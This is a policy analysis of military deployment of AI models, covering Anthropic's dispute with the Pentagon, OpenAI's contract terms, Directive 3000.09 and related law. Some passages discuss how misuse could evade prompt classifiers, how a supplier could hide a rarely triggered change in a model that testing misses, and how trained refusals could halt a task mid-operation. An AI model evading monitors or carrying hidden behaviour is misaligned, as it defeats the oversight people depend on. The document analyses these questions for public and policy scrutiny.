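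Monitoring works better against repeated misuse. If a single unit sent all ten prohibited prompts, a reviewer would need to recognise only one to start an investigation. The classifier would be very unlikely to miss all ten if its errors were independent, but they would not be, because a wording that gets past it once will probably do so again. A monitor is therefore more likely to expose a standing surveillance programme than a single forbidden search, provided that the people running the programme do not also review the flags.

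Reviewers on a classified network need security clearances and enough knowledge of a unit's work to tell a breach from an unusual but legitimate request. OpenAI says it has assigned engineers and safety researchers with clearances to the Pentagon's system. It does not say how many there are or whether they read flagged prompts.

The monitor on Claude Gov scores each prompt separately, which also suits a chatbot better than an agent, because an agent may take a harmful step long after the prompt that started it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff trying out a model trained for long-running tasks saw failures that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access.

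### Testing and replacing a model

OpenAI could respond that way because it could see what its model was doing and stop it. With Claude Gov, the customer has both of those powers. If Pentagon users encountered a similar failure, Anthropic would depend on them to report it, and correcting it would require a new model, more testing and another approval.

This arrangement protects the Pentagon from interference during an operation. In his memorandum of March 2, 2026, Michael warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. That cannot happen to a model that stays fixed after delivery. On March 17 Michael still told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation, but in his declaration a week later he discussed only the risk in new versions. By the summary judgment stage, the government was arguing that Anthropic might "poison"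 a future model, and its lawyers said real-time access was not the Pentagon's true concern.

A hidden change in a new version is a more realistic danger than a remote switch. The Pentagon and the cloud providers defend against it by testing each model before they approve it. The government offered no evidence that these tests would miss a change introduced by Anthropic, and the court counted this against the government. That may be enough legally, but it does not show that the tests would work. OpenAI's tests missed failures in a model it had built itself and had no wish to sabotage. A supplier that wanted to hide something could make it appear only in rare circumstances, which a tester would have to guess. As the court observed, though, many defence software vendors could put an unwanted function into an update, so the problem isn't limited to Anthropic or to AI.

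Replacing models gives both the supplier and the customer some leverage over how AI is used. A supplier can refuse to provide its next model, but the old one keeps working, so the customer misses an improvement but can continue a prohibited use. The customer can switch suppliers, though this takes time once other software relies on the model. Scientific American noted that each of Claude's integrations has to be removed separately. Michael told Vincent and other reporters in September 2026 that the work on Maven had moved to other models months earlier. The dependence on Claude therefore delayed the Pentagon by some months but did not give Anthropic lasting leverage over what the Pentagon does with AI.

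### Hosting and access

Whoever runs the servers controls who logs in, what the model connects to and when it is switched off. For Claude Gov, the Pentagon and its contractors have that control. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 it has no "kill switch". This protects the Pentagon from sabotage but also leaves Anthropic unable to stop misuse.

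A supplier may still learn from its partners how its model is being used. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's role in a military operation while talking to a software vendor. The record does not show what concerned the executive, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Because the Pentagon treated the question as a reason for distrust, other suppliers may be more hesitant to ask about how their models are used.

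Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two remaining restrictions. He described this as a role in approving operations. If he described the proposal accurately, it was a fragile procedural constraint, because Anthropic could neither see nor block a prompt and so could not have held up an operation whose commander decided not to call.

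OpenAI says it kept much more control, that it has "full discretion" over its safety stack, and that its personnel are "in the loop". Its post describes engineers who help the government use the system and researchers who help improve it over time, which is a looser role than the approval of each action that "in the loop" usually implies.

This account is in tension with the Pentagon's complaints about Anthropic. A company that runs classifiers on a live system and can update them at will could presumably start blocking a type of request in the middle of an operation. Michael said he feared something similar from Anthropic, which had no such power. Perhaps the Pentagon trusts OpenAI more, or values the monitoring enough to accept the risk. OpenAI's control may also be narrower in practice than its post implies, for example because changes need the Pentagon's approval. The published material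 does not show which explanation is right.

The firmest technical limit on either system may be the host's control over what the system connects to. An interviewee told Scientific American that Claude runs on top of existing software in closely controlled parts of the classified environment. It has no link to "effectors", a term that includes weapons, according to the interviewee. Without such a link, Claude cannot fire anything, whatever a user types. But the Pentagon and its contractors maintain that separation, and they could end it without asking Anthropic for a different model.

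### Whether cloud-only hosting rules out autonomous weapons

OpenAI claims that keeping its models in the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons. The argument has some force because an enemy can jam a drone's radio link, and a drone that depends on a distant server is then useless or has to fall back on whatever software it carries. A round trip to a data centre also takes time, which matters if the target is a fast-moving vehicle or an incoming missile. Keeping the model off the device does prevent that model from choosing targets when a weapon is out of contact.

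Many weapons keep a communications link, however. A drone could send a picture to a data centre, where a model picks out a vehicle and returns its position. Simple software on the drone could then steer towards it. The model would have chosen the target without running on the drone, and if nobody approved the choice, the drone and the data centre together would make up an autonomous weapon. The link would only have to last until the drone received the position. The model could also choose the target before launch, and then the drone would need no link.

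Anthropic seems to have rejected a similar arrangement for this reason. According to Hvylya, which cites a report in The Atlantic based on a source familiar with the talks, the company concluded that the boundary between cloud and edge was "less a wall and more of a gradient". Drones can now take direction through mesh networks, in which devices relay messages for one another, and these networks can include cloud data centres. The company also expected armed forces to keep drones connected to the most powerful models whenever they could, because a better connection makes a drone more capable. One anonymous source is thin evidence of what Anthropic thought, but the point about mesh networks doesn't depend on that source, and it is enough to refute the claim that autonomous weapons require edge deployment.

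Another objection is that much of the danger involves no edge device. A model in a data centre can rank possible targets on a commander's screen, and people can then carry out the strikes. Michael Horowitz oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its directive on autonomous weapons. According to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he thinks the real risks have less to do with killer drones than with generals who trust their dashboards too much. This does not refute OpenAI, which promised only to keep its models from directing autonomous weapons, not to keep them out of targeting. But even if cloud-only hosting worked perfectly, it would leave open the more likely route to a wrongful death.

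OpenAI's best reply is that hosting is only one of its safeguards, alongside its safety stack, its cleared staff, the contract, and existing law and policy. The safety stack could be quite effective. A weapon that queried a model during flight would probably send a rapid series of similar images and request positions in a fixed format, and a classifier could learn to recognise that pattern much more easily than it could recognise an analyst's intentions. Engineers working alongside a unit might also notice someone connecting a model to a weapon. The contract adds less, because it bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

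Together, these safeguards make a stronger case than the argument about the edge does, but outsiders cannot check them. OpenAI has not published the whole contract, and in March 2026 The Intercept (2026) complained that the company had released only snippets and that readers had to take its word for the rest. A commentary from the University of Oxford also described the full scope of the safeguards as uncertain and said the parties had negotiated them hastily, in private and without oversight from Congress. In its post, OpenAI does not say what the safety stack's classifiers look for, how often they have blocked a request, who reads the flags, or whether the Pentagon can overrule the company, all of which someone assessing the system would want to know.

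The redacted section on "System Oversight" in the February 27 contract document might answer some of these questions. The Intercept's other September 8 report found no equivalent section in the papers released for Google and xAI. That is weak evidence that those companies have less oversight, because the government had not yet produced their agreements for classified networks.

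## What contracts, law and military directives require

### The "any lawful use" memorandum

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's acquisition chief to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8. The order is part of an AI strategy he signed (Department of War, 2026), which also requires models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Anthropic refused such a clause. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the eight companies that reached agreements with the Pentagon in May accepted a similar phrase, "for lawful operational use".

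An "any lawful use" clause removes the supplier's own restrictions and leaves those that would exist anyway, in the Constitution, statutes, treaties and the law of war. Defense One (2026) took it to mean that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general. That seems right about what a supplier can insist on, but the Pentagon can still impose stricter rules on its own staff, as it has for autonomous weapons.

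The remaining protection depends on what the law forbids, which is less than many people assume. For example, intelligence agencies can buy Americans' location records. The clause also leaves the first judgement about what is lawful to the government's own lawyers, and the supplier may never see their advice on a classified operation.

The Pentagon's internal rules are easier to change than a statute. Hegseth's strategy set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning those Congress did not impose. It also ordered officials to bring existing AI policy into line with the strategy. Hegseth wrote in it that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The directive on autonomous weapons is non-statutory, but it has its own waiver procedure, and the strategy does not specify whether the board can bypass that procedure.

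### OpenAI's published terms

OpenAI accepted a clause allowing "all lawful purposes" and negotiated some limits alongside it. The clause continues: "consistent with applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". These words add little that OpenAI could enforce, since the Pentagon decides its own operational requirements and the published text does not identify the protocols.

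The sentence on weapons bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no other rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the sentence does not restrict using the system to direct it. Similarly, the model may not take over "other high-stakes decisions" if those authorities require a person's approval. OpenAI's publicly stated red line unconditionally rules out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, so the contract language is considerably weaker than the principle it is supposed to protect.

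The original surveillance terms were also weak. They prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but almost any real programme has some constraint. They barred use for domestic law enforcement except as permitted by applicable law, including the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military as police.

On March 2, 2026, OpenAI announced an addition that is an improvement. It covers tracking and monitoring of Americans, whether constrained or not, including through data that the government has bought. However, it prohibits only "deliberate" tracking and "intentional" surveillance. If an analyst used a model to study every phone that passed a foreign embassy in Washington, and the records included 2,000 American commuters, the Pentagon could argue that it was watching the embassy and never intended to monitor the commuters. The addition also begins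 with the words "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer might read as limiting the ban to surveillance that is already illegal, although it is more natural to read the ban as independent of existing law.

OpenAI says the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the service without a new agreement. This restriction could protect Americans more than the wording about intent, because an auditor can check which agencies have accounts without judging anyone's intent. But the promise is not in the contract language OpenAI published, and other parts of the military also analyse intelligence.

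### Whether the contract fixes today's rules

A limit that depends on other rules can disappear when those rules change. OpenAI says the Pentagon must keep to the current standards even if it later relaxes them, because the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". The published phrases only partly support this claim.

| Published phrase | Does it fix a version? | Likely effect of a later change |
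|---|---|---|
| "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | No | The limit shrinks or grows with the rules |
| "DoD Directive 3000.09 (dtd 25 January 2023)" | Yes | The 2023 testing requirement arguably stays |
| National Security Act of 1947 and the 1978 surveillance act | No; the years identify the acts | The amended acts probably apply |
| Executive Order 12333 and "applicable DoD directives" | No | The president or the Pentagon can change them |
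| March ban on deliberate tracking | Not needed; the ban is in the contract itself | The ban stays, unless "applicable laws" limits it |

Only the sentence about testing refers to a specific version of Pentagon policy. That sentence requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before the Pentagon deploys AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. The limit on directing autonomous weapons is in a different sentence, which refers to "Department policy" without a date. If the Pentagon dropped its requirement for human control, OpenAI would have a decent argument that the old testing requirement still applied, but a weak one that the old requirement for human control did.

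OpenAI could reply that a court should read the sentences together, and that naming the 2023 directive shows which policy both sides had in mind. The unpublished terms may also fix all the rules at the date of signing, but if they don't, OpenAI's claim is too broad.

### Who would detect a breach, and what would follow

The remedy OpenAI names for a breach is ending the contract, which it says it could do "as with any contract". It would first have to learn of the breach from the monitoring it says it runs, its cleared staff, or someone in the government. If an analyst got past the classifiers by describing a forbidden search as routine, the analyst's colleagues would be the most likely to know.

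Termination also comes too late to prevent the harm that justifies it. A supplier that ended its contract would lose the revenue, while the Pentagon could move the work to another supplier. The threat of termination is therefore more credible against an ongoing programme that depends on one company's model than against a single misuse.

A presidential order has made it riskier for a supplier to act on a breach. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which missions depend. The same sentence covers material changes made without the government's "knowledge and approval". It is unclear whether government approval would excuse a company that blocked a use, or only one that modified the system. On a strict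 reading, the memorandum is meant to prevent companies from having the kind of power OpenAI has to update classifiers on a live system.

The memorandum also orders agencies to terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. This extends to their work as subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. A company that cut off one military customer over a suspected breach could put its other national security work at risk, though a single dispute would probably not count as repeatedly acting against the policies. The memorandum prohibits "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but this adds little protection against surveillance that officials have authorised and consider lawful.

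### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. Its updated version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if it can select and attack targets by itself once activated, even if an operator supervises it and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected.

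The difference between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be slight in practice. If an operator picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks and fires a missile that homes in on them, the missile is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends it into a valley to destroy any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, because a type of tank does not count as a specific group.

The directive requires designers of both kinds of weapon to let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for not clarifying the 2012 wording. The vagueness has a practical purpose, since a crew defending a ship from missiles has far less time to think than a team planning an air strike. But it makes a violation hard to prove.

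Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, reads the phrase as requiring people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually (cited in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). A person therefore does not have to approve every attack. For example, an officer might study an area, conclude that only enemy vehicles are there and launch a drone that then chooses which ones to hit.

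The rest of the directive supports Sayler. It defines weapons that attack without further human input and sets out how to get them approved, which would make little sense if a person had to approve each attack. Michael Horowitz, whose office led the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

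OpenAI's weapons clause has a serious problem because it applies where policy "requires human control", whereas the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons requires human *judgment*. OpenAI could argue that judgment over the use of force is a form of control. But the Pentagon could make a strong case that its policy allows an approved weapon to select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, so there is no requirement of human control for the clause to enforce.

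#### Senior review and testing

The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons that use lethal force before formal development and again before the military puts them into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

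The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon attacks only within the area and time its commander intended. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must stop the attack or request further instructions. Lawyers must also review the weapon's legality. A weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, mission, targets or environment take it substantially outside the earlier approval.

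Testing has to be realistic and include enemies who try to defeat the system. Changes made after a weapon is in use require appropriate tests to make sure that safety features still work. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, so it does not require perfection.

These testing duties may conflict with Hegseth's strategy, under which the Pentagon is to deploy new AI models within 30 days of their public release. A month may be enough to check an office assistant, but it is very little time to test how a new model behaves in a weapon. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's operational testing office, which sets the directive's standards for realistic tests, also faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

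#### Exemptions and waivers

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review but remain subject to the rest of the directive. They include semi-autonomous weapons and autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment. Supervised autonomous weapons are also exempt when they defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles.

The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines or autonomous systems that are not weapons. An AI agent that breaks into an enemy's network on its own therefore needs no approval under these rules, whatever damage it causes.

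The exclusion of systems that are not weapons matters most for language models. The directive covers weapon systems that suggest or prioritise targets for an operator, but a program that ranks targets on a commander's screen, separately from any weapon, arguably falls outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which it acknowledges would require a new definition. Such a change could bring tools like Maven under the directive. Without it, the directive, which is the policy people most often cite as a safeguard, may not apply to the military use of chatbots that causes the most concern.

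In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review, but not the requirements for human judgment and testing. Basumallik and colleagues describe a provision of the defence act for fiscal 2026 that requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of a waiver, giving the reason, the weapon involved and the expected duration. Earlier acts require a briefing after any change to the directive and, until the end of 2029, annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These requirements help Congress find out about decisions but don't let it stop them in advance.

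#### The revision ordered in 2026

NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, 2026, and review it every year after that. In a letter dated June 12, Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would manage the risks of a fast rewrite. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might manipulate poorly tested systems to cause such incidents, because a host country might then withdraw US access to its bases.

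The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for adjusting the definitions without replacing them. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since the deadline passed. A revision could make the policy stricter or looser, but NSPM-11 as a whole is aimed at faster adoption.

### Civilian agencies and the European Union

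US civilian agencies follow different rules, set out in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. The memorandum treats an AI use as "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. That would include using a model to largely determine who receives disability payments, but not to correct spelling in the letters about those decisions.

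For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system beforehand, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. People affected by a decision should have a way to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply and requires them to stop any use that doesn't meet these requirements, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual ones. These rules emphasize the person affected more than Directive 3000.09 does, and they apply whether or not the software is part of a machine.

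M-25-21 excludes national security systems. NSPM-11 called for a separate policy on those systems within 90 days, as consistent with the civilian rules as "appropriate". That word lets officials drop any civilian rule they think does not fit military work. They might drop appeals, for example, since it is hard to see how one could work for someone on a list of targets.

Contract terms for civilian agencies have been moving closer to the Pentagon's. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, published a draft clause that would let agencies use a supplier's AI for any lawful government purpose. It would also bar suppliers from making their systems refuse work because of their own discretionary policies. If the agency adopted this draft, the clause would apply to trained refusals and classifiers as well as written usage policies.

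Another OMB memorandum, on "unbiased AI", applies to both military and civilian purchases. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon issued contract templates on October 20 to implement it. The templates require suppliers of language models to provide documents showing that their products meet the administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The government can use contracts to demand detailed information about a model's behaviour, but these templates are not designed to reveal how the government uses the model.

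The European Union's AI Act is more specific about human oversight. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendation. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match, with exceptions for certain police and border uses. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to delay them by up to 16 months.

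Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company operates them. A face-recognition program could therefore be subject to the human oversight rules in Article 14 at a police station but exempt from them at an army checkpoint. European armed forces still have to obey national law and the law of war, but the EU's most detailed rules on human oversight do not cover their exclusively military systems, even when a mistake could lead directly to an air strike.

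### Proposals in Congress and at the United Nations

The US Congress may put some of the Pentagon's own rules into statute through the annual defence bill. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version of the fiscal 2027 bill that would write the directive's review process into law. Even if the process itself did not change, the Barrier Removal Board could no longer waive it, because the board can waive only requirements that are not statutory.

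The committee's text also keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Liang says the text elaborates on this principle by requiring ways for a person to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, as well as records of how the system selected its targets. NOTUS objects in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the bill still does not explain what human judgment would look like. Both descriptions are fair, because the bill would guarantee an operator certain controls without specifying how much thought the operator must give to using them.

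A few provisions are more definite. The bill would forbid using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though it would allow AI to help select nuclear targets. It would also create a record of failures and near misses. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in several competing bills. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. Congress had not finished the bill by early December, when The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were still considering what it should say about chip exports.

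Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a more measurable rule that would give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to defences that have to react faster. The proposal is not part of a pending bill. Software could easily enforce the delay, but five seconds is hardly enough to check who is in a building.

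The defence act for fiscal 2026, which is already law, requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that "major" means at least 500 users a year. A powerful model that a team of 40 uses to plan strikes might therefore be exempt from the mandatory assessment. The schedule is also slow for a technology whose suppliers release new models every few months.

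In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill on the Pentagon's commercial AI suppliers. It would apply mainly to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to disclose who has access to their models, past security incidents, and cases where a model evaded safeguards or acted without being prompted. Vincent reports that companies would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report a serious flaw or worrying behaviour. They would also have to certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

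The bill would meet a real need by helping the Pentagon notice dangerous models. But the information would go from the supplier to the Pentagon, so the bill would do little to expose forbidden uses by the Pentagon itself. It was still a proposal when Vincent described it on October 8, and there is no sign that either chamber has passed it.

On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The governments did not decide whether the text would be legally binding. The United States had proposed five years of work towards a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

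The decision itself creates no new limit on any weapon. The negotiators will probably have to deal with "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase that Congress has left undefined. CNAS (2023), a Washington research institute, describes it as a centrepiece of the US position in the UN talks. A text based on it could win American support and still let each government decide how much judgement is appropriate.

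## Whether a supplier may limit how a military uses its model

Existing law and Pentagon policy do not prohibit every use that a supplier may find unacceptable, so a supplier that wants to rule out the others has to write the limit into its contract. Anthropic tried to keep two such limits in 2026, and the Pentagon replaced the company. The lawsuits that followed were mainly about what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms. The courts did not have to decide whether a supplier should set such limits at all.

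### How the dispute developed

Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. For about two years, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had identified no supply-chain risk before March 2, 2026.

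The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked for a clause permitting all lawful uses. From December 4 to March 4, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, exchanged polite emails and draft contract language. On January 15 Amodei wrote that the company's proposals came from its understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from any wish to second-guess the military. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one. Both sides were blunter in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

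Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is indispensable.

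Amodei said on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and a little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media. Hegseth also declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred military contractors from paying for Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

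Hegseth made the formal designations on March 3 under two laws. Section 3252 of title 10, which Congress passed in 2010, protects the military's national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the information technology that agencies buy more generally. Anthropic challenged both designations on March 9. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under the 2018 act can petition the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, so that challenge went there without first going to a trial court. The challenge to the designation under the older law went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, along with the challenges to Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott.

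Lin suspended the measures before her on March 26, but the D.C. Circuit declined on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude throughout the litigation, regardless of the outcome in San Francisco.

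### The case for leaving the decision to the Pentagon

Put as strongly as possible, the Pentagon's position has three premises:

1. Within the law, elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide how the armed forces operate.
2. A supplier that forbids some lawful uses takes over part of that decision, although no voter chose the supplier or can remove it.
3. Armed forces plan and train around their tools, so they cannot safely depend on one that its maker may withhold or restrict.

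If all this is right, the Pentagon should refuse such limits and avoid suppliers that insist on them.

Anthropic accepts that elected leaders have authority over military operations. Amodei's statement of February 26 acknowledged that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But that authority does not include a right to buy any product on any terms. An aircraft maker that builds only airliners does not usurp the president's power to order an air strike. In the Defense Production Act, Congress provided for cases where the country needs a product that its maker will not sell. Hegseth raised the option of using the act but did not do so.

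The claim that a private limit transfers part of the decision is stronger than the comparison with airliners suggests. In February 2026 Claude was the only model of its kind in the Pentagon's classified work, so a ban on using Claude for something was close to a ban on using any such model for it. The term "mass surveillance" is also vague. If analysts want to run 50,000 phone records through a model to find a foreign spy's contacts in the United States, someone has to decide whether that is mass surveillance, and a supplier that wrote the ban will expect a say.

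Hegseth exaggerated, however, when he accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". A supplier has no veto over a customer that can take its work elsewhere, and Hegseth had told the company that he had many other vendors. But moving the work took months, so a supplier's limit can still matter for a while.

The worry about dependence is the most convincing part of the Pentagon's case. Michael supported it with two incidents, but the evidence for both is thin.

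In his memorandum of March 2, the sole rationale for the designation that Lin reviewed, Michael wrote that Anthropic had demanded an "approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that he meant a proposal, made at a December 2025 meeting, that the Pentagon call the company for real-time exceptions. The District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations apart from the usage policy. If Michael remembered the meeting correctly, the company was offering to loosen its terms, because the bans otherwise had no exceptions. The offer was still a poor one, because an officer facing a volley of missiles has no time to call the company. An exception for missile defence, agreed in advance, would have served both sides better.

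Michael also complained about the executive who had questioned Claude's role in a military operation while talking to a software vendor. The operation apparently took place in January 2026, though Lin did not name or date it in her order. Michael himself wrote that the company's terms clearly allowed the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to it. One question to a business partner is weak evidence that a company will withhold its product, and if the executive thought Claude would do the job badly, the Pentagon should have wanted to know. Still, a commander might reasonably be uneasy on hearing that a supplier was asking about an operation.

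Anthropic's best answer to the worry about dependence is that it cannot switch off or alter a model the Pentagon is already running. That answers the most alarming version of the worry, but a milder one remains. A supplier's opinions about proper uses influence what its model refuses, so the model could stop a task in the middle of an operation without anyone at the company intervening. Testing before approval is unlikely to reveal every such refusal.

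### The case for letting the supplier set limits

Anthropic bases its argument about weapons on its knowledge of its own product. It told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. A developer has seen its model fail in thousands of tests and knows things about those failures that a customer would take a long time to discover. The Pentagon would presumably want that information.

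Even if a model is unreliable for a military use, it doesn't follow that the developer should be able to forbid that use. A helicopter manufacturer tells its customers how much weight the aircraft can carry, and an air force that exceeds the limit in an emergency does so at its own risk. Unreliability seems to justify warnings, test results and help with the Pentagon's own trials more than a ban. A ban can also do harm by keeping a worse method in use, for example if a tired crew misidentifies four vehicles in a hundred and the model misidentifies three.

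Anthropic could answer that a model's errors are more dangerous than the error rates suggest, because 200 drones running the same model may all make the same mistake at once. It could add that a warning works only if someone follows it. A supplier that cannot see how the customer uses its model cannot tell whether the customer ignored the warning, so it has some reason to insist on a clear rule from the start. These replies support a temporary limit. Amodei wrote that some uses were beyond what "today's technology" can do safely and reliably, which implies that the limit should end when the technology improves. A contract could specify the tests a model would have to pass before the limit is lifted.

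The surveillance limit is harder to defend on engineering grounds. Anthropic made one technical point, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, but its main argument was that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance "that existing law was not written to address". This argument has considerable merit. The government can already buy Americans' location records, but until recently the labor needed to study them helped protect people's privacy. An analyst who needed an hour to work out one person's routine would take about 500 working years to cover a million people. A model could do it in days, without any legislator having voted for the change.

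However, this argument rests partly on values. Perfect accuracy at identifying enemy vehicles would weaken the objection to using Claude in autonomous weapons, but perfect accuracy at tracking Americans would strengthen the objection to using it for mass surveillance. Anthropic openly opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Many people share that view, but knowing how to train a language model gives a company no special authority on citizens' rights, and democracies usually fix outdated laws by passing new ones.

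Anthropic needs no special authority merely to decline a sale, because its refusal binds nobody else. The government can still buy from a competitor, and Anthropic can still lose the contract. Amodei's offer to help with a handover matters because an orderly exit answers much of the worry about dependence. The freedom to decline is weakest when a supplier has no competitors and the country is at war, because declining then determines what the military can do. Even then, compelling the company under a law that Congress wrote for the purpose would be more appropriate than labelling it a saboteur.

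Most of the Pentagon's case and most of Anthropic's can therefore both be right, since each has good reasons to refuse a deal on terms it dislikes. If they had simply stopped doing business, a court would have had little to decide.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function into it, or otherwise subvert it. In its first instructions for applying the law, the Pentagon described the danger as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". Michael argued that Anthropic's restrictive terms met the definition because they would give the company a veto over operations.

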